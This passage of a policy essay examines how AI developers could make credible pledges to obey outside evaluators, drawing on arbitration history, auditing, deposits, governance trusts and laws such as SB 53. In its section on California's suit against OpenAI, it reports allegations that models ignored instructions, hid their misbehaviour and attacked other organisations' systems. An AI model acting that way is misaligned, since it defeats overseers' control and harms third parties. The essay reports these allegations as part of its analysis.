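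Laurence Helfer and Anne-Marie Slaughter, whose earlier work Posner and Yoo had criticised, replied in *Why States Create International Tribunals* (2005). They had never claimed that independence was enough, and it was one of thirteen factors on their list. They accused Posner and Yoo of confusing effectiveness with compliance, and of leaving out many of the bodies that private people can petition directly. The three tribunals that scored highest on both independence and effectiveness were the European Court of Justice, the European Court of Human Rights and the WTO's appeals body. Posner and Yoo had set aside the European courts because Europe is a political community, and had argued that the WTO was no improvement on the older trade panels.

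Helfer and Slaughter think states create independent tribunals to make their promises more credible. Such a tribunal makes it more likely that somebody will detect a violation and call it one. States still limit the judges, for example through the rules for appointing them, and judges also feel pressure from their profession. Helfer and Slaughter call this "constrained independence". They add that states have been creating more independent tribunals and bringing more cases to them. This trend is hard to reconcile with Posner and Yoo's argument, although states may also create courts out of idealism, as Posner and Yoo suggest they have done after major wars.

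The objection about compliance seems right. States that consent to each case separately, unlike those bound by a general agreement, can keep out any dispute they could not bear to lose, so the rulings are likely to be easier to obey. The International Court's worse compliance record in cases brought under general agreements may reflect harder disputes as much as independent judges.

Posner and Yoo's argument also requires two opponents who can each reject a biased arbitrator. The public cannot reject an evaluator chosen by an AI company, so their theory is a reason to give the people who rely on a pledge a say in choosing the evaluator. It also suggests that a company bound only by its reputation will abandon an evaluator who uses the role to pursue a separate cause.

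### Choosing and paying the evaluator

A company that chooses its own evaluator can find one quickly and look for the right expertise. It has less influence over the rulings if it appoints the evaluator for a long term, before either of them knows what the questions will be, and gives up the right to dismiss it. The evaluator may still become lenient near the end of the term if it hopes to be reappointed.

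The company could instead choose the evaluator jointly with its insurers or main customers. In disputes between states, each side often names one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. Posner and Yoo expect more bias from this method than from a single arbitrator chosen jointly, because an appointee may be careless, outwitted or tempted by a private benefit when agreeing on the third. They think states use it when they do not know enough to pick a neutral person themselves. For an AI pledge, it is also unclear who would choose for the public.

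Drawing the evaluator from a panel helps only if the company cannot pick its favourite. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, founded in 1899, is essentially a list of arbitrators from which states choose. Posner and Yoo argue that it added little, because states worried more about getting a biased arbitrator than about finding a capable one. A random draw takes the choice away from the company, but it needs a large panel. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, whereas few organisations can evaluate frontier AI.

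Randomly reassigning evaluators too often also wastes what they have learned. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when a client's books take time to learn. An evaluator of AI models would also have to learn the company's internal systems. Before passing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, American lawmakers considered requiring companies to change their financial auditors regularly. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, testified in favour, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

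An evaluator's independence depends on how it is paid as well as who appoints it. If several companies pay into a fund and the fund pays a flat fee, none of them can cut an evaluator's income after a harsh ruling. The fee has to cover the cost of doing the work properly. A company that joined voluntarily could still stop contributing, so the fund would be safer if it collected several years' payments in advance. Philanthropic funding would avoid the fee, but donors have opinions about AI and may own shares in a developer. An evaluator that depends on grants may also worry about which findings its donors want.

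### Levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much an AI audit can establish. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and mostly assess particular systems. At the second, auditors see more confidential information, take less on trust and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

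The group recommends that all frontier developers meet the first level now and that the most advanced meet the second soon. Some of its members work for METR and Apollo Research, which would gain business from wider auditing. Still, a company that promises to defer to an evaluator could name one of these levels in its promise, so that outsiders know how much an approval relies on the company's own claims.

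Financial auditing has an overseer that AI assessment lacks. In the United States, a nonprofit corporation decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, along with a system for accrediting auditors. They would also require auditors to disclose their financial ties, and would impose a waiting period on people moving between developers and auditors, in either direction. Developers now usually negotiate a separate contract with each assessor and seldom publish its terms. Brundage and colleagues would standardise these terms so that companies cannot shop for favourable ones.

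These measures would probably help, but Gujarat already had certificates, limits on repeat business and penalties for false reports. In every auditing market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. An AI industry that copied established auditing would therefore copy this weakness, unless it changed who appoints and pays the auditor.

### When the evidence is inconclusive

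Even an honest, well-informed evaluator sometimes can't tell whether a system is safe. METR was in much the same position when it assessed Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. In another invented example, an evaluator tests 100 systems, 20 of them dangerous, and gets these results.

| Test result | Safe systems | Dangerous systems |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 48 | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 28 | 9 |
| Alarming | 4 | 10 |

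With the same evidence, the systems a company may release depend on who has the burden of proof. If the company has to show that a system is safe, it may release only the 49 with reassuring results, including one dangerous system, and must withhold 32 safe ones. If the evaluator has to show that a system is dangerous, the company may release 86, including ten dangerous systems, and must withhold only four safe ones.

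As before, a company earns 10 from a safe system and 5 from a dangerous one. If it accepts the burden, it expects 4.85 per system before its partners pay anything. It would expect 9 without a pledge, so the partners must pay at least 4.15 to make the promise worthwhile, slightly more than the 4 they offered earlier. If the burden is on the evaluator, the company expects 8.1 and needs only 0.9 from its partners, but they get much less safety in return.

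There is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on the company, because it holds most of the evidence. If an inconclusive result allows release, a company with worrying data gains by withholding it. The company has a reason to hand over anything that might reassure the evaluator if an inconclusive result blocks release. But a cautious evaluator could then block release indefinitely by calling everything inconclusive. A pledge can limit this by setting a deadline and requiring the evaluator to say what further evidence it would need to reach a conclusion.

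An evaluator that cannot reach a judgement should also say why. If the company has refused access to data, the pledge could block release until the company provides it. If nobody yet knows how to test for the danger, waiting longer may achieve nothing, so the pledge might allow release to a small group of users under close observation.

The evaluator should also give its best estimate of the danger, since readers may take "inconclusive" to mean "probably fine". In the example, 24% of the systems with inconclusive results are dangerous, slightly more than the 20% of all systems.

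Favourable findings need conditions too, because developers keep changing their systems. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings should state their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. The company would then need a new assessment after a major change. If an approval never lapsed, the burden of proof would shift back to the evaluator, who would have to discover the change and report it.

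## Deposits, governance rules and laws that raise the cost of breaking a pledge

A developer that cares only about money will break its pledge when the system being evaluated is worth more to it than its partners' future trust. It can guard against this by arranging in advance to lose something else if it breaks the pledge.

### Hostages

Rulers once secured treaties by handing over their children as hostages. The economist Oliver Williamson applied the idea to business contracts in *Credible Commitments* (1983). A buyer wants a supplier to build specialised equipment that would be worth little if the buyer cancelled its order. The supplier may refuse, or charge more to cover the risk. If the buyer puts up something it would lose by cancelling, the supplier can build the equipment and charge less.

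The developer in the running example gains 6.54 by releasing a system that the evaluator stopped. If doing so would forfeit a deposit of 7, the developer does better to obey, even in a single round. A deposit therefore works where reputation fails, such as in a known last round or when a company is close to bankruptcy. It can also add to the deterrent effect of reputation. When one system would earn 30, the developer gains 26.54 by overruling the evaluator and loses trust worth 20.7 (with δ at 0.9), so a deposit of 6 covers the difference. If the developer's own scientists know that the stopped system is safe, the gain is 10, and a deposit must exceed 10 to work without reputation.

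The only cost to a developer that always obeys is having its money tied up. With δ at 0.9, it wants a return of about 11% a year. If the deposit earns 4%, setting aside 7 costs it about 0.5 a year, well below the 2.3 it gains from its partners' trust.

Real deposits would have to be very large. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If obeying a stop would cost the company a tenth of one quarter's revenue, the deposit would need to be about $1.7 billion, less whatever its reputation is worth. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could afford the deposit.

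### Who holds the deposit

Williamson noticed that the holder of a hostage may be tempted to keep it. He suggested that a king who loves two daughters equally should send the ugly one as a hostage. The best hostage is worth a lot to the promisor and little to the holder. An evaluator that could keep a company's forfeited deposit would profit from accusing the company of breaking its promise. To avoid this, a bank could hold the money and pay it to a charity if a third party declared a breach.

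That third party will sometimes be wrong. Suppose that after a stop, a disobedient developer loses its deposit 90% of the time and an obedient one 10% of the time. Disobeying then raises the chance of losing the deposit by only 80 percentage points, so the deposit must exceed 6.54 / 0.8, or about 8.2.

A company that objects to the payment may ask a court to block it. This brings back some enforcement, although the court would only have to check whether the company had obeyed the evaluator's ruling. English and American courts refuse to enforce some contractual penalties that are out of proportion to the harm, and a company could argue that its deposit is such a penalty.

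Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a "public benefit" fund, according to La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. The pledge is not tied to anyone's rulings, so it gives the company no financial reason to accept an evaluator's judgement. A promise to hand over more stock each time it overruled an evaluator would give it one.

### Anthropic's trustees

A company can also give some power over its board to people who gain nothing from a release. Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust for this purpose in 2023. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), three lawyers who advised Anthropic on the design, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees hold special shares, which let them elect some of the company's directors. Under the original terms, trustees serve for one year at a time and choose their own successors after consulting the company.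 They also receive advance notice of certain major board decisions.

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The Tech Portal reports that the Trust now holds a single share that elects four of the seven directors. According to La Nación, the Trust elects only three by itself, and other shareholders elect three more, with the seven co-founders casting 50.1% of the votes. In this account, the Trust nominates the seventh director but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, to appoint or remove that person. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) notes that the committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister. If the seventh director sides with the founders, they can outvote the Trust's three directors.

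A vacancy can also end the majority held by the Trust's appointees. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors appointed by the Trust had become a majority of the board. After a director left in May, the board had three Trust appointees and three other directors, by the count of Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor.

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. They also do not run the company. If managers released a system against an evaluator's ruling, the trustees could replace the directors they elect, but those directors may be the ones who opposed the release. The Trust is therefore more useful for choosing a board that will take a pledge seriously than for stopping a particular breach.

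The original terms also let a large enough majority of stockholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The legal scholar Jesse Fried regards this as a strength, calling it a "kill switch" that will stop the trustees from going too far (quoted in Gioino, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, 2026). He and Idan Reiter warn against giving self-appointed people power to override investors in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026).

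Ben & Jerry's had independent directors who could overrule its owner, Unilever, to protect the company's social mission. In 2021 they announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Unilever overrode them the next year by giving the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. Fried concludes that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Trustees who try to hold a company to a very expensive ruling could also be overridden. If investors can cancel the trustees' power, it is least reliable when complying with a ruling would cost those investors the most money.

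### Making withdrawal slow and public

A company can protect a pledge more directly by limiting its own power to withdraw. On a seven-member board like Anthropic's, the three directors elected by shareholders and the seventh director together form a simple majority. If dropping the pledge required five votes, they would also need the vote of at least one director whom the Trust elects by itself.

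A notice period stops a developer from withdrawing on the day it receives a bad ruling, and some states have accepted similar periods in their declarations to the World Court. Suppose the developer must wait a year, by which time the stopped system will earn half as much because rivals have caught up. Releasing the system after the wait gains 5 − 3.46, or about 1.5, instead of the 6.54 gained by releasing it immediately. The notice period has to be longer than an evaluation. If the evaluation takes six months and the notice period is only three, a developer that sees worrying early results can withdraw before the evaluator has finished. The pledge could prevent this by continuing to cover every system submitted before the notice expired.

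The company might also have to publish its reasons for overruling the evaluator. Since 1992, when a committee chaired by Adrian Cadbury proposed the rule, British listed companies have had to follow a governance code or explain why they have not. An explanation does the company little harm if nobody reads it, but it gives journalists and staff something specific to dispute. A false explanation can also expose the company to legal trouble.

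Staff can make a pledge harder to break by resigning or speaking out. They are hard to replace, and they may know of a ruling before anyone outside the company does. But they can also use this power to oppose caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all of its 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board took him back. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* points out that those employees held valuable equity in the company. An employee with savings in the company's shares has a financial reason to want a blocked system released, however well the company protects whistleblowers.

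### Promising to obey if others do

Part of the cost of obeying a stop is losing customers to rivals. In the running example, suppose 4 of the 6.54 that the developer gains by disobeying is business that would otherwise go to a competitor with a similar system. If the competitor has to hold its system back too, the developer gains only 2.54 by disobeying. Reputation alone will then keep it obedient if δ is at least 0.52, rather than 0.74. A company can get this benefit from a conditional pledge, in which it promises to accept rulings if its competitors do the same.

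If two companies each wait for the other to commit first, neither may ever do so. They can avoid this by signing a common agreement that takes effect once enough companies have joined. The clothing brands behind the Bangladesh Accord also committed themselves jointly. If each company's pledge depends on its rivals keeping theirs, the condition should allow for an occasional defector. When a company has four rivals and each has an independent 90% chance of keeping its promise, there is only a 66% chance that all four will keep it, but a 95% chance that at least three will.

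Agreements of this kind can break competition law. The American Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and companies that agree to delay their products are restricting what customers can buy. Good intentions are a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that such bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument.

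Even a public offer can be legally risky. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law, acted against the advertising company Valassis. Its chief executive had told analysts how Valassis would price its services, depending on what its only major competitor did. A pledge such as "We will delay if they delay" also depends on a competitor's actions, although its purpose is different.

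Developers would face less legal risk if each made its own agreement with an evaluator, and the evaluator judged each system separately and never shared one company's plans with another. They could also ask legislators for an exemption. European law is somewhat more permissive. In 1999, partly because of the environmental benefits, the European Commission approved an agreement among manufacturers to stop selling the least efficient washing machines.

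### How a voluntary statement can create liability

A company's promise to obey an evaluator is voluntary, but some laws apply once the promise is made. The FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices, which the Commission has long taken to include statements likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. In 2011 the Commission accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and Facebook settled. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion because the Commission said it had violated that settlement. The Commission generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so most of the financial risk comes from a second violation.

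A company that promises to obey the evaluator deceives people if it never meant to obey, or if it keeps telling customers that it obeys after it has stopped. Breaking the promise is not by itself deceptive, since the company may have sincerely meant to obey and later changed its mind.

Listed companies also must not mislead their investors. Under American securities law, a company can be liable for material false statements it makes knowingly or recklessly, and even for innocent mistakes in the document with which it first offers shares. In 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued the Brazilian mining company Vale, alleging that it had manipulated safety audits and then told investors that its dams were stable. One of the dams had collapsed in 2019, killing 270 people. Vale settled for $55.9 million.

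Vale allegedly misdescribed what outside experts had established. A developer that openly overrules its evaluator does not mislead its shareholders in this way, and they may even profit from the release. Shareholders in Anthropic and OpenAI have one other legal route, because both are public benefit corporations, whose boards must balance profit against a stated public purpose. According to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026), shareholders can sue a board for neglecting that purpose if they hold 2% of the stock or $2 million worth. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares. But directors who make an informed and disinterested decision are protected, so meeting to consider the release carefully beforehand would probably shield them.

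California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with what they publish. The framework must describe how they use outside assessors. The law also prohibits developers from making materially false statements about whether they are following the framework, but excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

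A developer that wrote "we will not release a system that our evaluator stops" into its framework would therefore have a legal duty to obey. It could still escape this duty by amending the framework, since SB 53 requires only that it publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter, and only the state's attorney general can sue.

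### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state claims that OpenAI's unsafe development and testing created a public nuisance, and that the company violated the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The suit makes no separate claim under SB 53.

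The suit relies partly on OpenAI's promises about safety and security. Bonta says these are deceptive because the company was developing models that ignored instructions, hid their misbehaviour and attacked other organisations' systems, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on the claims. Florida had sued OpenAI and Altman earlier in the year. Its ten counts include deceptive practices and fraudulent misrepresentation, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

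California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted only the 80 or so incidents that OpenAI has reported, the two named defendants would owe about $400,000. But courts can count violations in other ways. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, counting each misleading marketing communication as a separate violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the suit would also force OpenAI to introduce monitoring and secure testing environments. Such an order could matter much more than the penalties.

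A win for California would show that general safety assurances can create legal risk for a company whose conduct does not match them, but not that a company must obey an evaluator. The table shows how the laws and a deposit would apply to a company that has promised to obey an evaluator and is then told to stop. "Deception laws" here means the FTC Act, securities law and the deception part of California's Unfair Competition Law.

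| What the company does | Deception laws | SB 53, if the promise is in the framework | Deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases the system, having never meant to obey | Apply, but intent is hard to prove | Applies | Forfeited |
| Releases it openly after an honest change of mind | Usually do not apply | Applies | Forfeited |
| Releases it and claims to have obeyed | Apply | Applies | Forfeited if the breach comes to light |
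| Amends the promise openly, then releases it | Usually do not apply | Usually does not apply | Forfeited if the notice period is still running |

### Whether liability makes companies promise less

A company's lawyers may read that table and advise it to promise nothing. The sportswear company Nike became similarly cautious after an activist, Marc Kasky, sued it under the same Unfair Competition Law over its public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. When California's Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed in 2002, Nike held back its next corporate responsibility report for fear of being sued over what it said, so for a while the public learned less about the factories. Nike settled in 2003 and published another report in 2005.

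The loss depends on which promises disappear. If a company deletes "we are committed to safety", its partners lose very little, because they could never have shown that it broke its word. A precise promise to obey an evaluator is more valuable but easier to sue over. A company that means to keep it has less to fear from liability than one that does not, just as an obedient developer pays only 0.5 a year for its deposit. If only companies that mean to keep the promise still make it, partners can tell which ones they are.

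This sorting fails if honest companies often lose in court over clumsy wording or reasonable mistakes. SB 53's good-faith exception should reduce that risk, and large developers cannot stay silent because the law requires them to publish a framework. But a developer can still write one that leaves every release decision to its own managers. A legislature that wanted more would have to specify some of the framework's content, for example by requiring developers to say whether they will accept an evaluator's rulings and how much notice they will give before they stop accepting them.

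## What states did after promising to accept arbitration

States have been promising to accept outsiders' decisions for more than two centuries, although no official can sue a national government over its promises as an attorney general can sue a company. The Dutch jurist A. M. Stuyt catalogued 467 arbitrations between states from 1794 to 1989. He recorded whether the parties complied in 220 of them, and they did in 206, or 94%. If the parties refused to comply in all the other cases, the rate would be 44%. The true rate is probably well above 44%, because a state that wins an award and is never paid has good reason to complain in public.

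Most of these arbitrations settled a dispute that the parties already had. There is much less evidence about general agreements to arbitrate future disputes, and it reflects less well on the states.

### Britain and the *Alabama*

During the American Civil War, a shipyard near Liverpool built the *Alabama* for the Confederacy. Its crew captured or burned more than sixty Northern merchant ships before a Union warship sank it in 1864. The United States wanted Britain to pay for the damage because British officials had let the ship sail. In 1865 the foreign secretary, Lord Russell, refused to arbitrate. He said that the British government was the sole guardian of its honour, and that no foreign ruler could judge whether its ministers had acted in good faith.

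Later ministers changed course, and in 1871 the two countries signed a special agreement, the Treaty of Washington. Each side would choose one arbitrator, and the rulers of Italy, Switzerland and Brazil would choose three more. The negotiators also agreed that the arbitrators would judge Britain by whether it had used "due diligence" to stop anyone fitting out warships in its ports, as the treaty required of a neutral country. Britain denied that this had been the law in 1862 but let the arbitrators apply it. Its ministers therefore knew before they signed that they would probably lose, and had some idea of how much Britain would have to pay.

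Britain threatened to walk out of the arbitration when the American lawyers also claimed the cost of prolonging the Civil War, which could have come to hundreds of millions of dollars. In June 1872 the arbitrators announced that they would disregard these claims. In September they awarded the United States $15.5 million. The British arbitrator refused to sign, but Britain paid within a year.

*Adjudicating in anarchy*, a 2004 article by Ginsburg and Richard McAdams, dates the modern era of dispute resolution between states to this payment, which nobody could have forced Britain to make. Britain had practical reasons to pay. The award was only about 4% of its government's annual revenue. If Britain had refused, American shipyards might have built raiders for its enemies in the next war, threatening its merchant fleet, the largest in the world. Britain also had claims of its own. In 1877 another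 commission under the same treaty awarded it $5.5 million for American access to Canadian fishing grounds, and the United States paid despite loud complaints.

### Promises that left out the hard cases

At an 1899 conference in The Hague, Russia proposed a general agreement in which governments would promise to arbitrate a short list of minor matters, such as disputes about postal treaties. Germany objected to any compulsion, and the final convention only recommended arbitration for legal questions. The convention also created the Permanent Court of Arbitration, the list of arbitrators described earlier. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration (2026), it administered 251 cases in 2025 and has 127 member states, but most of its work now involves claims by investors and companies rather than disputes between states.

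In 1903, Britain and France went further and promised to send legal disputes to the Hague court for the next five years, unless the disputes affected "the vital interests, the independence, or the honour" of either country. Only the two governments could decide whether a dispute did. A dispute serious enough to risk war would almost always affect one country's vital interests, so either government could refuse arbitration in the most serious cases. Other governments liked this arrangement and signed dozens of similar treaties.

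The American secretary of state John Hay negotiated several arbitration treaties. In 1905 the Senate insisted on approving the special agreement for each dispute as a separate treaty, which required a two-thirds vote. President Theodore Roosevelt thought this made the promise worthless and dropped the treaties. Hay's successor, Elihu Root, accepted the condition in 1908. The United States was promising little more than that its president would ask the Senate for permission to arbitrate.

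President William Howard Taft tried to remove the exceptions for honour and vital interests. In 1911 he signed treaties with Britain and France to arbitrate every dispute that could be decided by principles of law or equity. If the two governments disagreed about whether a dispute qualified, a joint commission of six, three from each country, would decide. A reluctant government would be bound only if five of the six agreed that it did, so at least two of the three members from its own country would have to vote against it.

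The Senate struck out the commission's power to decide whether a dispute had to go to arbitration. It then excluded immigration, the admission of foreigners to public schools, territorial integrity, the debts of individual American states and the Monroe Doctrine (the policy of keeping European powers out of the Americas). The senators could foresee rulings they would have hated on these subjects. Several Southern states, for example, had repudiated bonds held by foreigners, which helps explain the exclusion for debts. The Senate approved what remained by 76 votes to 3 in March 1912, but Taft never put the amended treaties into force.

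William Jennings Bryan, US secretary of state from 1913, negotiated treaties that asked less of governments than arbitration did. Two countries would refer any dispute they could not otherwise settle to a standing commission, which had a year to investigate and report. They promised not to go to war in the meantime, but could do as they liked afterwards. About thirty governments signed. Because they did not have to obey the report, they could include disputes about honour and vital interests, which they had refused to submit to arbitration.

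The commissions received almost no cases. In 1990 the United States and Chile finally used their 1914 treaty to settle compensation for the families of Orlando Letelier, a Chilean exile, and his colleague Ronni Moffitt. Agents of the Chilean secret police had killed them with a car bomb in Washington. The commission set the sum at about $2.6 million in 1992, and Chile paid. By then Chile had returned to democracy, and both governments wanted to end the dispute.

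### The optional clause

After the First World War, the League of Nations asked a group of jurists to design a permanent court. The jurists wanted every member to be able to sue every other, but the great powers refused. A compromise in 1920 let each state choose whether to accept such suits by making a declaration. This provision became known as the optional clause, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which replaced the League's court in 1946, kept it as Article 36(2) of its statute.

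A state that makes a declaration accepts the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice as "compulsory ipso facto and without special agreement" towards any other state that has accepted the same obligation. It gains the right to sue those states and undertakes to appear if one of them sues it, according to the Court's *Declarations recognizing the jurisdiction of the Court as compulsory* (2022). It makes this promise without knowing who will sue it or over what. Of the promises states have made, this comes closest to a deference pledge on open-ended questions.

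In 1947, 34 of the 57 members of the United Nations (60%) had made declarations. By 2005, 66 of 191 members (35%) had done so, according to *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice* (Llamzon, 2007). The share has since risen slightly, to 39% of the present membership. Iceland's declaration in February 2026 brought the number to 75, according to ASIL's *International Law in Brief* (2026). The United Nations' official list puts several countries in brackets, including Brazil, Bolivia, Colombia and El Salvador, because they ended their declarations or let them expire.

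Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council with a declaration in force accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. In *The United Kingdom remains a steadfast supporter of the International Court*, Langrish, speaking as the British government's legal adviser, cited the declaration as evidence of Britain's support for the Court. States have been more willing to accept the Court's jurisdiction over particular subjects, and the United Nations counts more than 300 treaties that provide for this.

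The United Nations Charter obliges members to comply with the International Court of Justice's judgments in their cases. If one does not, the other party may ask the Security Council to act, but the Council does not have to, and any permanent member can veto a resolution against itself. Llamzon found that, as of 2007, the Council had never used this power.

### Reservations and exits

States usually attach conditions, called reservations, to their declarations. The best known is in the American declaration of 1946, which excluded matters within the domestic jurisdiction of the United States "as determined by the United States of America". Senator Tom Connally added the quoted words, which made the reservation self-judging, meaning that the United States could avoid a case by announcing that it concerned domestic affairs. The Philippines has a similar reservation for disputes that it "considers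 to be essentially within its domestic jurisdiction", as Llamzon notes.

A state has to answer in court only to the extent that its opponent would have to, so a state that made one of these reservations could have it used against it when it sued. The drafters may not have expected this. France had a self-judging clause when it sued Norway over unpaid loans. Norway invoked the French clause, and in 1957 the Court found that it had no jurisdiction. One of the judges, Hersch Lauterpacht, went further and argued that France's declaration was void, because a state that decides for itself whether it is bound has accepted no obligation. France dropped the clause two years later. Bulgaria used the American reservation in the same way when the United States sued it for shooting down an Israeli airliner with Americans on board, and the United States withdrew the case in 1960.

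States can also add reservations when they see a dispute coming. Canada's declaration, as reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database, lets it add, amend or withdraw reservations, effective as soon as it notifies the United Nations. In May 1994 Canada excluded disputes about its measures to conserve fish in the northwest Atlantic. Ten months later, Canadian officers seized a Spanish trawler in international waters. Spain sued, and the Court held in 1998 that it had no jurisdiction because of the reservation.

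A state can time its entry too. The same database records a declaration that Iran made on 26 June 2023, the day before it sued Canada. A state that joins with a particular lawsuit in mind risks much less than one that joins and waits. Britain guards against this by refusing to be sued by any state whose acceptance is less than a year old.

### Four refusals

#### The Beagle Channel

Argentina and Chile promised in 1902 to arbitrate their future disputes, with the British Crown as arbitrator. In 1971 they agreed to arbitrate the ownership of three small islands at the mouth of the Beagle Channel, near the southern tip of South America. Five judges of the International Court of Justice heard the case, and the Queen could approve or reject their decision but not change it. In 1977 the judges awarded the islands to Chile. Argentina declared the award null in January 1978.

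Argentina's military government then prepared an invasion and came within hours of launching it in December 1978, before Pope John Paul II offered to mediate. The two countries signed a treaty in 1984, after Argentina had lost the Falklands War and returned to democracy. Chile kept all three islands, but Argentina's refusal won it a more favourable boundary at sea than the award had implied. The refusal also led to an expensive mobilisation and six years of hostility with Chile, which secretly helped Britain in the 1982 war.

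#### France and the Nuclear Tests cases

Australia and New Zealand sued France in 1973 to stop it testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the Pacific. They relied on France's declaration under the optional clause and on a general treaty of 1928 on settling disputes peacefully. France replied that the Court had no jurisdiction, because the declaration excluded national defence and the treaty was no longer in force, and it did not appear before the Court. In June 1973 the Court ordered France to avoid tests that dropped radioactive fallout on the two countries. France tested that summer and the next, and withdrew from both commitments in January 1974.

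The Court never decided whether the tests were legal. In December 1974 it dismissed the cases because France had announced that it would stop testing in the atmosphere. It treated those public statements as legally binding because France had intended to be bound by them. Before then, France had faced protests across the Pacific and an Australian trade-union boycott, but it had completed its tests. Lawyers disagreed at the time about whether such interim orders were binding, and the Court did not settle the question until 2001.

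#### Nicaragua and the United States

In 1946 the United States declared that it accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice and would give six months' notice before ending that acceptance. On 6 April 1984 it tried to exclude disputes about Central America with immediate effect. Three days later Nicaragua sued it for mining Nicaraguan harbours and supporting the Contras, an armed rebel movement. In May the International Court of Justice (1984) rejected a US request to remove the case from its list, and in November it held that the notice period applied.

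The United States then withdrew from the case. In October 1985 it gave notice that it was leaving the optional clause altogether. The Court ruled against it in June 1986 and found that it owed Nicaragua compensation. The United States paid nothing, vetoed Security Council resolutions that called on it to comply, and gave the Contras another $100 million that year. A new Nicaraguan government, which wanted American aid, dropped the claim for compensation in 1991. The United States lost the power to sue other countries under the optional clause and a good deal of standing as a defender of international courts, though it is hard to say how much these losses mattered.

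The United States never invoked the Connally reservation in this case, but withdrew instead. It could hardly have described mining another country's harbours as a domestic matter, so there seems to be some limit to what a government will claim under a self-judging clause.

#### The South China Sea

China ratified the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1996 and so accepted its procedures for compulsory arbitration. In 2006 it excluded certain subjects, including sea boundaries and military activities, as the convention allows. The Philippines began a case in 2013 about China's claims in the South China Sea. China argued that the case was really about sovereignty and boundaries, and refused to take part. The convention leaves questions of jurisdiction to the tribunal, which decided that it could hear most of the claims.

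In July 2016 the tribunal found that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the sea, and that it had violated Philippine rights. China called the award null and void and has kept its artificial islands. The Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, who had taken office two weeks earlier, chose not to press the award because he hoped for Chinese investment. His successor began invoking it again and in 2023 gave American forces access to four more bases. The added access was a setback for China, though the confrontations at sea might have led the Philippines to grant it even without the award.

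### Counting who complied

Researchers have tried to find out how typical these refusals are. Ginsburg and McAdams reviewed the ICJ's whole docket. According to Llamzon, they counted a state as non-compliant if it delayed carrying out an order for more than a year. Posner and Yoo, who argued for dependent tribunals, sorted the results by how each case came to the Court. The figures cover 1947 to 2003 and leave out 53 cases with no verdict either way.

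| How the case reached the Court | Complied | Did not comply | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special agreement | 12 | 2 | 86% |
| Clause in a treaty | 9 | 6 | 60% |
| Optional clause | 4 | 6 | 40% |

Overall, states complied in 25 of 39 cases, or 64%. The compliance gap between special agreements and the optional clause looks large. If the route to the Court made no difference, a gap this unusual would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. But the gap rests on very few cases. In 2002 the Court awarded the Bakassi peninsula to Cameroon, which had sued Nigeria under the optional clause. Ginsburg and McAdams recorded non-compliance, but Nigeria withdrew its troops in August 2006, which Llamzon considers full compliance. Counting this case as compliance raises the 3% to about 8.5%.

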